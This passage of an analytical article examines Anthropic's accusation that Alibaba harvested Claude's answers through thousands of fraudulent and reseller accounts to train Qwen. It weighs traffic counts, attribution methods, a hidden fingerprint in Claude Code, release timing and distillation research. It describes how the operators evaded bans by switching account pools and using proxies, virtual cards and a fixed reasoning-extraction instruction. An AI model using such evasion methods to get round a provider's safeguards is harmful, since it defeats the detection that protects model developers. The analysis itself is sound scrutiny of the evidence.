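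This would still fall under Anthropic's ban on using Claude to build a competing product, though it isn't distillation. AI developers everywhere now use coding models this way, and it requires far fewer exchanges than harvesting does. Individual engineers could have started using Claude through a transfer station on their own initiative, as many Chinese programmers do. Anthropic attributes it to Alibaba but doesn't say whether management knew or approved.

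### How the two counts fit together

Anthropic has now published two totals for Alibaba, and the second is more than five times the first.

| | June letter | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 22 April to 5 June (45 days) | May to July (92 days, if it covers all three months) |
| Exchanges | more than 28.8 million | over 151 million |
| Average per day | 640,000 | about 1.64 million |
| Accounts | almost 25,000 | nearly 5,000 in the first pool, no figure for the second |
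| Busiest day | not reported | nearly 3 million exchanges from more than 3,500 accounts |

The periods overlap by 36 days, from 1 May to 5 June, and Anthropic does not explain how the totals relate. They add up to about 180 million exchanges, but that sum could count many exchanges twice. If the September total already includes everything in the letter from 1 May onwards, only the exchanges from the last nine days of April need to be added. Assuming steady traffic, those number fewer than 6 million, which makes the combined total about 157 million.

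The simplest explanation for the jump is that traffic grew. Suppose that both counts are complete and measure the same thing. Steady traffic during the letter's 45 days would put about 23 million exchanges in the shared period, which leaves 128 million for the 56 days from 6 June to 31 July:

$$\frac{151{,}000{,}000 - 23{,}000{,}000}{56} \approx 2.3 \text{ million exchanges a day}$$

That is more than three times the earlier rate. Traffic may have been uneven, but that makes little difference to the later average, which is 2.2 million exchanges a day if all 28.8 million in the letter took place after 1 May and 2.7 million if they all took place in April. On this reading, the campaign must have run fairly close to its peak of nearly 3 million a day for eight weeks. Most of it would have happened after Anthropic had measured the first part and was writing to the Senate about it. The operators'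 quick recovery from a ban makes this timing believable, but it would not reflect well on Anthropic's defences.

Anthropic may instead have discovered more of the traffic later. Investigators who link new accounts to a lab can go back and count what those accounts did in previous weeks. If so, the June figure was too low for the period it covered, and traffic grew less over the summer than calculated.

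Anthropic may also have changed what it was counting. It describes the September figure as "distillation attacks", which on its face excludes Alibaba's use of Claude for research. But Anthropic uses the phrase loosely. It describes its total for Zhipu, a Chinese lab also known as Z.ai, the same way, though most of those exchanges were used to clean up material that Zhipu had already collected. If the September figure for Alibaba includes work of that kind and the June figure doesn't, the two aren't comparable.

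The letter and the report might describe partly separate operations, since the letter gives a total of almost 25,000 accounts and the report describes a first pool of nearly 5,000. But both figures could also fit a single operation. The second pool could have held about 20,000 accounts, or the letter's total could include every account that appeared over 45 days, most of them short-lived, with only a few thousand active at any one time.

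More than one of these explanations could be true, and what Anthropic has published doesn't favour any of them. The company attributes at least 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, but this doesn't show that the campaign grew fivefold.

Anthropic's report also covers six other labs. Anthropic counted over 23 million exchanges for Moonshot between May and July, 12.1 million for DeepSeek in 14 days, 3.4 million for Zhipu in 17 days and 400,000 for Xiaomi in 20 days. It gave no totals for SenseTime or MiniMax. Alibaba's total is by far the largest, but DeepSeek's daily average of about 860,000 exchanges was roughly half of Alibaba's.

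## How strong is the evidence against Alibaba?

Anthropic makes four claims: that the traffic occurred, that the accounts behind it were fraudulent, that Alibaba's people ran the operation, and that Claude's answers helped train Qwen. Each needs its own evidence. Anthropic could be right about the traffic but wrong about who sent it, or only about how the answers were used.

| Claim | What Anthropic has published | What outsiders cannot check |
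|---|---|---|
| The traffic occurred | totals, periods, the busiest day, the Claude models involved | the request logs |
| The accounts were fraudulent | numbers of accounts and, for one pool, how they hid their users | sign-up, payment and connection records |
| Alibaba's people were behind it | a statement of "high confidence" | how Anthropic connected the accounts to Alibaba |
| The answers trained Qwen | three Qwen version numbers and a short description of the process | how Anthropic knows, and what Alibaba trained on |

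Anthropic's claim about the amount of traffic is the easiest to believe, because the company records requests for billing and is unlikely to have miscounted them on this scale. It is harder to tell which requests belonged to the campaign.

The claim of fraud is also fairly secure, partly because the term is so broad. Anthropic does not sell to Chinese companies, so any account that secretly served Alibaba would count as fraudulent. Nearly 5,000 accounts that work together and combine measures such as virtual cards and disposable email addresses are hard to explain innocently, although plenty of people use one of these for privacy. Anthropic also says that proxy services often use stolen cards and stolen API keys, but it doesn't say whether anyone did so in this case.

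### How Anthropic links accounts to a lab

Anthropic described its attribution methods in February, when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It said it had compared IP addresses (the network addresses that accounts connect from), request metadata and infrastructure, and that industry partners had confirmed the attribution in some cases.

An IP address can reveal an operator if someone forgets to use a proxy even once. But Alibaba rents out servers, so an address registered to Alibaba may be used by one of its cloud customers.

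Request metadata is the information sent with a request besides its text, which can include the version of the customer's software and its settings. Anthropic didn't say which metadata it used. In February, metadata produced the most specific results. Anthropic said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Such links are strong evidence if the details are genuine, but someone can fake metadata, and linking an account to an employee doesn't prove that the employer approved.

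Infrastructure means the servers, payment methods and other resources that accounts share. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, used the same payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. Patterns like these are good evidence that one operator controls a group of accounts, but weaker evidence of who the customer is, because a proxy service uses the same infrastructure for many customers.

Partners can help by reporting the same activity on their own platforms, but their reports are independent confirmation only if they identified the lab themselves. For MiniMax, Anthropic also checked the timing against the company's public product plans and saw nearly half of the traffic move to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

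Anthropic has described none of these methods in connection with Alibaba. In September it wrote only that it had attributed the campaigns since February "with high confidence" to specific Chinese labs, a statement that covers Alibaba. Anthropic doesn't define "high confidence". American intelligence agencies use the phrase for judgements based on good information, and they warn that such judgements can still be wrong.

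The same report contains much more evidence for some other cases. For the network of fake dating apps, Anthropic published web domains, a network address and the names of app packages, which other companies can look for in their own records. It gave no such list for Alibaba or any other lab accused of distillation. According to The Express Tribune, analysts had similarly complained that an earlier Anthropic report, on hackers linked to the Chinese state, left out the technical details others needed to verify its attribution. Anthropic has a reasonable motive for secrecy, since operators who learn how it caught them can avoid the same mistake. But it could show the evidence privately to an independent investigator, and it has not announced any such review of the Alibaba case.

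One possible source of metadata has become public. *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers* (Schmalbach, 2026) describes a hidden marker in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. If a user has set the program to send requests to an address other than Anthropic's, it compares that address with 147 domains, including alibaba-inc.com, and a list of keywords, including "dashscope", the name of Alibaba's service for access to AI models. If there is a match, it replaces the apostrophe in the line "Today's date is" with one that looks almost identical. It also writes the date with slashes instead of hyphens if the computer is set to a Chinese time zone. According to Reuters' *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool source says*, an Anthropic employee called this an experiment, launched in March, to prevent unauthorised resale and distillation.

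The marker would be poor evidence against Alibaba by itself. Its four possible apostrophes and two date formats allow only eight combinations, so it can't identify which of the 147 domains a request went through. The list of domains also includes Baidu, ByteDance and what appear to be independent resellers. A lab can avoid the marker by harvesting answers without Claude Code. Anthropic hasn't said whether it used the marker in this case.

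### Could something else explain the traffic?

The most innocent explanation is that Alibaba's programmers were using Claude to write code, as many evidently were. According to Caixin's *Alibaba Bans Staff From Using Anthropic AI Tools Over Security Concerns* (2026), an Alibaba insider said that employees would have to uninstall Anthropic's products and switch to Qoder, the company's own assistant, from 10 July. Alibaba imposed the ban because of the hidden marker. In March, Alibaba was planning to reimburse employees who bought outside AI development tools, according to GMT8 Press' *Alibaba is currently pushing forward with an internal plan* (2026). Ground News' *Why Alibaba Just Banned Its Employees From Using Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Ant, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba, had given its staff corporate Claude accounts through entities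 in Singapore.

The volume of traffic does less to rule this out than it might seem. Suppose that a programmer with a coding agent makes 300 requests a day, a figure chosen only for illustration. The busiest day would then represent

$$\frac{3{,}000{,}000}{300} = 10{,}000 \text{ programmers}$$

or about three for each of the 3,500 accounts. A company of Alibaba's size could have that many people using Claude, and resellers do split accounts between customers.

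The fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning is much harder to explain as ordinary coding. A few programmers might want to read the reasoning, but thousands would not ask for it in identical words every time. Anthropic also says Alibaba used Claude for engineering work, so both copying and coding probably occurred. It is unclear how much of the 151 million was coding.

Daily totals would help show whether the traffic came mostly from employees coding or from an organised harvesting operation. Employees' traffic should have fallen sharply after the ban took effect on 10 July, whereas an organised operation could have carried on. Anthropic published only one total for May to July.

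A reseller could also have added the instruction, since it handles every request. Saved conversations that include Claude's reasoning would be worth more to a buyer, so a reseller might insert the instruction into all its customers' requests and remove the extra text from the replies. In that case, the same wording would appear in requests from thousands of unrelated people. Alibaba might be a customer, a buyer of the saved conversations, or both, without having run the operation.

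Two details in Anthropic's account count somewhat against the possibility that a reseller added the instruction. When Anthropic banned the first pool of accounts, the traffic moved to the second. If different resellers ran the two pools, finding the same instruction in both would suggest that they shared a customer. Anthropic also found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi in some of the accounts. If those requests lacked the instruction, a reseller was probably not adding it to everything. But Anthropic doesn't say who ran each pool or whether the DeepSeek and Xiaomi requests contained the instruction. It could publish both facts without revealing much about its methods.

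The presence of DeepSeek and Xiaomi also raises the possibility that Anthropic credited Alibaba with other companies' traffic. Anthropic clearly knew that the accounts were mixed, and the fixed instruction would have let it sort individual requests instead of assigning whole accounts to one company. A moderate error would not change the overall picture either. If a fifth of the exchanges belonged to someone else, Alibaba's total would still be about 121 million. To bring it down to the 23 million that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot, the error would have to be

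$$1 - \frac{23}{151} \approx 85\%$$

Sharing could therefore make the total too high, but it is unlikely to have created the whole case against Alibaba.

An outside contractor is harder to rule out. A data company could have collected the answers on its own initiative and sold them to the Qwen lab, much as Anthropic says vendors sold conversations to SenseTime. That would fit the fixed instruction, the two pools and the conversion into training data. Alibaba would still have benefited, but it might not have known how the company got the answers.

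The published evidence suggests that the accounts were much more likely to be deliberately harvesting Claude's reasoning than doing ordinary coding. The evidence that Alibaba directed this is weaker, and depends mostly on trusting Anthropic's private records. There is some reason to trust them, because Anthropic gave specific grounds for its attributions in February. The House committee's finding that Alibaba bought access from relay operators is also consistent with the accusation, though it doesn't show how Alibaba used that access.

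### Do the release dates fit?

Two of the three Qwen versions that Anthropic says benefited, 3.5 and 3.6, came out before the periods it measured.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 February | Alibaba releases the first Qwen 3.5 model |
| 24 February and 2 March | more Qwen 3.5 models follow |
| 2 April | Alibaba releases Qwen3.6-Plus |
| 16 April | Alibaba releases Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a smaller open-weight model |
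| 22 April | the period in Anthropic's letter begins |
| May | the period in Anthropic's September report begins |
| 20 May | Alibaba unveils Qwen3.7-Max |
| 5 June | the period in the letter ends |
| July | the period in the September report ends |

The dates for Qwen 3.5 and the smaller 3.6 model come from OproAI's copy of Qwen's release log. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-Plus* confirms that the 3.5 series came out in February, and a press release from Alibaba Cloud (2026) gives the date for Qwen3.6-Plus.

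The first Qwen 3.5 model came out 65 days before the measured traffic began and Qwen3.6-Plus came out 20 days before, so none of the counted exchanges can have helped to train either model before its release. The operators used Claude Opus 4.6 and the later Opus 4.7, which makes it harder still to link the alleged copying to the first Qwen 3.5 model. Opus 4.6 was available by 2 April, when Constellation Research's *Alibaba's Qwen launches new flagship LLM with Qwen 3.6-Plus* (2026) mentioned it, but it would have to have come out well before mid-February for its answers to be used in training that model.

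Anthropic may have counted only part of a longer campaign. Its totals cover particular periods, and it never said that Alibaba's first request arrived on 22 April. Its February post, published a week after Qwen 3.5 appeared, accused only the three smaller labs, so if Alibaba's campaign had already begun, Anthropic either hadn't noticed the activity or hadn't connected it to Alibaba. Alibaba could also have bought older Claude conversations from resellers.

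Alternatively, the lab may have continued to train Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 after releasing them. Engineers often try out new training data on an existing model because that is cheaper than building a new one. A note or file name that mentioned Qwen 3.5 could then have led Anthropic to include that model, even if the public version was never trained on Claude's output. Or Anthropic may have been wrong about Qwen 3.5. It has not explained the dates.

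Qwen3.7-Max fits the accusation better. Alibaba unveiled it 28 days after the start of the period covered by the letter. At a steady rate, the operators would have collected about 18 million exchanges by then. Alibaba could have used some of them for supervised fine-tuning, which comes late in a model's development, but the schedule would have been tight. Alibaba also promoted the abilities that Anthropic says the operators wanted. According to TechNode (2026), the company advertised tasks with hundreds or thousands of steps and described a test in which the model made over 1,000 tool calls to improve a kernel. The resemblance is only weak evidence, because most leading labs wanted these abilities in 2026, and Alibaba was already promoting agentic coding with Qwen3.6-Plus three weeks before the measured traffic began.

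Most of the 151 million exchanges probably came too late to benefit even Qwen3.7-Max. Qwen3.8-Max is the obvious candidate to have benefited, but Anthropic doesn't mention it. Alibaba launched that model two months after Qwen3.7-Max, according to Fortune (2026).

Anthropic can't see inside Alibaba's computers, but it could have learned something about the training from the requests sent to Claude. It says SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation pipeline and monitor training runs, and that Zhipu employees switched models because they thought the safeguards on the new ones were weaker. Anthropic must have seen unusually revealing material to know that. It says Alibaba's engineers used Claude to build training infrastructure, and they may have been just as careless. If they were, the evidence could be very good, but Anthropic hasn't said so.

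### What the US government says about Alibaba

On 8 September 2026, two days before Anthropic's fuller account, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made their own accusation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they said Alibaba and five other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

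The agencies devote long passages to DeepSeek and Moonshot, but only one sentence gives details about Alibaba. It differs from Anthropic's account in almost every respect:

| | NSA, CISA and FBI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Period | late 2025 | April to July 2026 |
| Models copied | "Claude-4, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, and GPT-5" | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 |
| Abilities sought | software engineering, customer service dialogue, image and character creation, training methods | software engineering, agentic and long tasks, kernel development, reasoning |
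| Qwen models improved | the Qwen family in general | Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 |
| Exchanges and accounts | no figures for Alibaba | more than 28.8 million, then over 151 million exchanges, through thousands of accounts |

Software engineering is the only subject that clearly appears in both accounts, although the agencies' vague reference to training methods may overlap with Anthropic's claim that Claude helped with reinforcement learning. The accounts appear to describe different activity, so the agencies' account provides some support for the general claim that Alibaba distils Claude but doesn't confirm the campaign of April to July or Anthropic's figures for it. The agencies' date of late 2025 would help to explain how Claude's answers could have reached Qwen 3.5, because it is early enough for Alibaba to have used them in a model it released in February.

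It is unclear how far the agencies reached their conclusions independently of Anthropic. They give no source for the sentence about Alibaba. But they evidently had information beyond Anthropic's public reports, because they accuse StepFun, which Anthropic has not named in its distillation cases, and cover attacks on models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The NSA may also have its own intelligence.

But some of the agencies' material closely resembles Anthropic's. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies cite industry disclosures about networks of tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts and report that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours. Anthropic published both details in February, when it also said it was sharing technical indicators with the authorities. If the agencies' sentence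 about Alibaba also came from Anthropic, it adds little independent evidence. The reference to GPT-5 suggests that the agencies had at least one other source, perhaps OpenAI.

The agencies also got dates wrong. They write that DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, long after DeepSeek had released R1. This is a reason not to rely heavily on their date of "late 2025", though they could still be right about Alibaba.

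### Alibaba's response

Alibaba has made no known public statement about the accusation. In June it had no comment, according to The Next Web. It also had not answered the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper sympathetic to its side, when the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). People Matters reported in July, after the ban on Claude Code, that Alibaba still had not responded publicly. In September it again did not immediately reply to Reuters, as cited by Internazionale. No denial, admission or legal filing has come to light since.

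Alibaba's silence about the accusation is very weak evidence of guilt. The company called the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies baseless and challenged it in court, so its silence here could mean that it finds this accusation harder to deny. But the Pentagon's listing was an official act that a court could overturn, and Anthropic's letter was not. A detailed denial could also have created legal risks for Alibaba, whose shares trade in the United States, especially if its managers were unsure what their own engineers had done. Because Alibaba has stayed silent, though, nobody has offered a competing account of the traffic.

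Others have defended Alibaba. Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, told Chen and Zhang that distillation is common throughout the industry and that Anthropic wants to hold back China's progress. China's commerce ministry has rejected the idea that Chinese companies distilled American models (CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The foreign ministry dismissed the agencies' advisory as smears (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026). None of these responses addresses the accounts, the fixed instruction or the particular Qwen models.

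### What Anthropic stands to gain

Anthropic competes with Qwen, and it filed to list its shares in the same month that it wrote to the Senate. Investors might worry less about cheap Chinese models if they believed that those models depended on copying Claude and that the government would soon stop the copying. Anthropic dated the letter two days before export restrictions on its newest models began, but The Next Web linked the two and described the letter as an attempt to show that protecting American models was compatible with letting companies sell them.

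These interests don't make the accusation false. Anthropic would risk a lot by inventing a campaign, because investors can sue a company that misleads them before a listing, and other labs see some of the same operators. It also published details that make it look bad, including how quickly the traffic resumed after it banned the first pool of accounts.

Anthropic's interests are more likely to have affected what it chose to count and how it described the results. They matter most for the claim that Claude's answers improved Qwen, because Anthropic has its strongest policy interest in that claim and has published the least evidence for it. If true, the claim supports Anthropic's argument that Chinese progress doesn't show that chip export controls have failed. Millions of harvested answers would not support that argument if they made little difference to Qwen.

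## How much could the harvested answers improve Qwen?

The operators collected more than enough text to fine-tune a large model, and experiments on smaller Qwen models show that a few thousand well-chosen examples can greatly improve coding and agentic skills. It is much less clear how much the answers improved Alibaba's best models, which were already strong and had a lot of other training. Even Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, accepts that outsiders can't easily measure how much a particular campaign helped.

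### How much text, and at what price?

Anthropic counted exchanges, not tokens, so any figure for the amount of text is an estimate. Suppose that Claude wrote between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens in an average exchange, including the reasoning that the operators made it write out. For the 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter, that gives

$$28.8 \text{ million} \times 1{,}000 \approx 29 \text{ billion tokens}$$

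$$28.8 \text{ million} \times 5{,}000 = 144 \text{ billion tokens}$$

Anthropic's list price for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 was $25 per million output tokens, and resellers usually took 70 to 90% off.

| Estimate | June letter | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | 28.8 million | 151 million |
| Output tokens | 29 to 144 billion | 151 to 755 billion |
| Cost at list price | $0.7 to $3.6 million | $3.8 to $18.9 million |
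| Cost at resellers' prices | $0.07 to $1.1 million | $0.4 to $5.7 million |

These costs cover only what Claude wrote. Anthropic also charged customers $5 per million tokens they sent, and in an agentic task the software usually resends the whole history at every step. At list price, an average of 20,000 input tokens per exchange would add about $2.9 million to the letter's total, although Anthropic charges much less for text it has recently processed.

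Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, assumed much longer exchanges, of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, his response to Anthropic's February accusations. At that length, the exchanges in the letter would total 288 to 720 billion tokens. Lambert didn't say whether he was also counting input. If he was, that could explain much of the difference.

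Lambert's team fine-tuned Olmo 3 on 20 billion tokens, and he thought a set ten times larger would be reasonable. The lowest estimate for the letter is larger than Olmo 3's set. The highest estimate for September is nearly four times what he considered reasonable, so Alibaba's engineers may well have discarded most of the text.

A few million dollars is not much for Alibaba, and hiring people to write the same material would cost far more. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, points out that American labs buy worked solutions from companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which earn billions of dollars by paying experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Beren suspects that Chinese labs learn from models instead because it is vastly cheaper, and says that Zyphra, the AI company where Beren works, does the same. The US agencies made a similar point about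 DeepSeek, writing that its famous training cost of $5.6 million leaves out what it spent on distilled data, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

### What can a student learn from a teacher's text?

Early attempts to imitate a leading model were discouraging. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the results were about as good as ChatGPT's. But the models matched ChatGPT's style more than its accuracy, and on more targeted tests they had closed little or none of the gap, except on tasks well covered in their training data.

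In January 2025, DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 and got much better results by fine-tuning smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of which contained R1's reasoning. *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (2025) describes the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version as exceptionally good at reasoning. DeepSeek reported that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen version scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself. The smaller models learned from text alone, as Qwen would have had to learn from Claude. Training on full reasoning probably explains much of the improvement over 2023, though the smaller models were also better to begin with than those trained in 2023.

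Other developers have since used less data or matched DeepSeek's results. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a set of 17,000 examples that Bespoke Labs built by checking R1's mathematical answers and running tests on its code. The OpenThoughts project later used a million examples to train a 32-billion-parameter model, which matched DeepSeek's own distilled model of that size on mathematics and coding tests. The project ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments to decide how to build its next set, of 1.2 million examples. Alibaba would have needed to do similar work to turn raw transcripts into a good training set.

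Agentic skills can require even fewer examples. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 2,322 filtered recordings of a stronger model using websites. The trained model beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two older leading models, on a test of web tasks, and it also improved on kinds of site not seen in training. Filtering the recordings and keeping the stronger model's reasoning intact both contributed to the result. Having the stronger model reason less made the recordings better and cheaper, so longer transcripts aren't necessarily more useful.

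The experiment closest to the Alibaba case is in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026). The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on 15,300 recordings of models working through command-line tasks. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of such tasks, rose sevenfold to 24.3%, which rivalled the best results of developers who used more than 30 times as much data.

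If each recording took 30 exchanges, the illustrative figure used earlier for an agentic task, 15,300 recordings would represent about 460,000 exchanges, less than 2% of the total in Anthropic's letter. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can bring significant gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs harvested. It published no figures, but the claim is easy to believe, at least for a student model that starts out weak.

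However, DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight Chinese model, was a better teacher than Claude in that experiment. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two models that Alibaba's operators allegedly copied, had the highest score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but students trained on its recordings were significantly weaker than those trained on DeepSeek's. The researchers found that students learned more from recordings in which the teacher's actions closely followed what the computer had just returned. A very capable model may skip checks that a weaker one needs to learn.

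*OpenThoughts* (2025) reports a similar result for reasoning. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1 even though it scored lower on the project's target benchmarks. Alibaba made QwQ, so it already had a good teacher it could use freely. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), a project on coding agents, used the open-weight Chinese model GLM-4.7 as its standard teacher.

These comparisons depend partly on how the researchers trained the students. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) examined a method that mixes answers from large and small teachers, on the theory that small students struggle to learn from large teachers. In the original comparison, the mixed method had updated the student's parameters a tenth as often. Once the researchers removed that difference, answers from the large teacher alone did as well or better. Opus could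 still have been a good teacher for a lab that was willing to experiment, especially if the student had many more than 32 billion parameters.

All these students were far weaker than their teachers, whereas Alibaba's best models were much closer to Claude. A strong student can already do many of the tasks its teacher demonstrates. At 30 exchanges per task, 28.8 million exchanges would cover 960,000 tasks. Suppose Claude completes 70% of them, including every task the student can do. The percentages are invented for illustration.

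| Tasks the student can already complete | Tasks on which Claude's solution is new to it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 624,000 |
| 60% | 96,000 |

The stronger student gets far fewer new solutions, but 96,000 new solutions is still six times the number of recordings in the Terminal-Bench experiment. Alibaba could find them by running Qwen on the same tasks and keeping the harvested answers to those it failed. The harvest could therefore have helped even a strong model, although nobody has published an experiment measuring how much.

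### Does Qwen write like Claude?

A model that learns from another model's text often picks up the other model's style. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested whether this leaves visible traces. They had 34 models from 11 labs write short stories, news articles and opinion pieces, up to 75 texts each. They then showed leading models one text at a time and asked which model had written it, without giving a list of candidates.

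The three best detectors (two Claude models and a Gemini model) identified the right lab for about 98% or more of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But they attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. One detector, Claude Fable 5.2, correctly attributed 93% of Kimi K2.5's texts and 77% of K2.6's to Moonshot, but none of K3's.

The detectors attributed most of Qwen3.8 Max's texts, however, to OpenAI's GPT. The two Claude detectors found several of GPT's habits in them but few or none of Claude's. This fits the US agencies' claim that Alibaba also distilled GPT-5.

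A detector that can't identify a new model may attribute its text to a famous model from another lab. Desai and colleagues therefore also compared the texts' style statistically, and found the same shifts. They concluded that the results were consistent with the public reports of distillation, but this doesn't prove that distillation happened.

Qwen3.8 Max is the Alibaba flagship most likely to have benefited from the harvest, because of its release date. Anthropic attributes more than six times as many exchanges to Alibaba as to Moonshot, yet Moonshot's model is the one that writes like Claude. Qwen3.8 Max would probably show at least some of Claude's style if Claude's answers had made up a large part of its fine-tuning data.

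But Desai and colleagues tested stories and journalism, while the operators wanted coding and agentic skills. Alibaba could have used Claude's transcripts only for code and other data for general writing. Later training could also have removed Claude's habits. The result is therefore moderate evidence against a broad influence of Claude on Qwen3.8 Max, but only weak evidence about its programming. It also doesn't settle Anthropic's claim about Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. A similar test on code and recordings of agents would be more informative.

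Some Chinese models have also told users that they are Claude. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, attributes this to training on Claude's text. These claims alone would be weak evidence of a secret campaign, because any lab that trains on web pages will collect some of the many conversations with Claude now on the public internet.

### How much of Qwen's progress does distillation explain?

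American officials have given rather different answers. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies' September advisory called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the accused companies' AI development strategy. The White House's April memo was more modest, saying that distilled models do not match the full performance of the original. Kratsios complained that they appear to match American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

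Both statements could be true, since a lab can depend heavily on distillation and still end up behind. But the agencies were describing six companies at once and did not estimate how much any Qwen model had gained.

Independent researchers mostly think that distillation helps but explains less than the agencies suggest. Lambert wrote in February that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would barely affect its next model, while the much larger amounts for Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve theirs. He still did not think distillation was crucial to those labs' abilities. He also warned that a strong teacher model's answers sometimes make a student model worse, and that researchers have to work out why case by case.

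Alibaba's total is far larger than the ones he was discussing, so his reasons matter more here than his conclusion. His main reason is that reinforcement learning is becoming more important. In reinforcement learning, a model has to learn from its own attempts rather than a teacher's, and generating those attempts takes most of the computing power. Zhipu's GLM-5, for example, went through supervised fine-tuning and then three stages of reinforcement learning, according to Interconnects. Harvested answers mainly help with the fine-tuning.

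In his later article, Lambert wrote that typical fine-tuning sets contain around a million requests and that good requests are often harder to get than good answers. He thought distillation was most useful when a lab enters an unfamiliar field, such as advanced physics, and that it was becoming less important overall. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, he objected to the term "distillation attacks" because it could give an ordinary technique a bad name, but he agreed that stopping API abuse matters for America's lead.

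Beren goes further and argues that Chinese labs would hardly slow down if they lost access to American models. On this view, a teacher's answers give a model a start on difficult problems, but most of its improvement then comes from reinforcement learning. Without a teacher, a lab can have its model attempt each problem many times and train it on the successes. DeepSeek trained a version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, which showed that a teacher isn't essential, although Beren concedes that this was less efficient and that the model behaved a little oddly.

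DeepSeek's own results also show that this argument is weakest for smaller models. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone scored 47% on the same mathematics competition, compared with 72.6% for the one that had learned from R1. Smaller models evidently gain a lot from learning from a stronger model. But the stronger model need not be Claude, since Alibaba can train its smaller models on the output of its larger ones, as it did with Qwen3.

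Alibaba may also have needed Claude less than its smaller competitors did. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that losing access would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent labs most, because big technology companies have plenty of their own data. Alibaba is one of the biggest of those companies. If it ran the largest campaign anyway, its engineers presumably thought the answers were worth having, though resellers charged so little that even a small benefit could have justified buying them.

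Claude's help with engineering could have mattered more than its answers. Beren writes that reinforcement learning is usually limited by a shortage of varied practice environments that a model can't cheat. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used Claude to help develop such environments. A model can keep making new training attempts in a good environment indefinitely, whereas a harvested answer is a single example. Anthropic did not say how many environments Claude worked on or how good they were.

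The evidence suggests that the harvested answers saved Alibaba time and money but did not give Qwen abilities it could never have gained without them. Saving even a month or two would still be valuable to a company that released three flagship models between April and July.

This partly supports Anthropic's argument about chip exports, though for a slightly different reason from the one Anthropic stressed. Lambert describes distillation as a way to get more computing power, because the teacher model runs on someone else's chips. A lab short of chips can use Claude to produce training data that it would otherwise have to generate itself. He still thought restricting chip sales would achieve far more than trying to stop distillation.

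### Do dangerous abilities carry over without the safeguards?

In February, Anthropic argued that distilled models were unlikely to keep the guardrails of the originals, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24k fake accounts*. In September, it went further and wrote that Claude's safeguards do not transfer at all. It added that, in its own research, a model distilled from a leading one could help achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking, even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about those subjects. Anthropic did not publish the experiments, so outsiders don't know which models it tested, how large the effect was or what it counted as dangerous.

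Some of Claude's safeguards can't transfer to a student model trained on its answers, because they are separate programs that Anthropic runs to block dangerous requests and suspicious accounts. Claude itself also has safe habits, such as refusing to help with a weapon, but a student model can learn such behavior only from examples of it. Requests about software rarely lead to refusals, and a developer who wants useful answers has good reason to filter out the few that occur.

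Even if Qwen lacks Claude's safeguards, Alibaba can train it to refuse dangerous requests. Whether it refuses them reliably enough depends more on Alibaba's safety work than on distillation. If Alibaba releases the model openly, users can remove that training.

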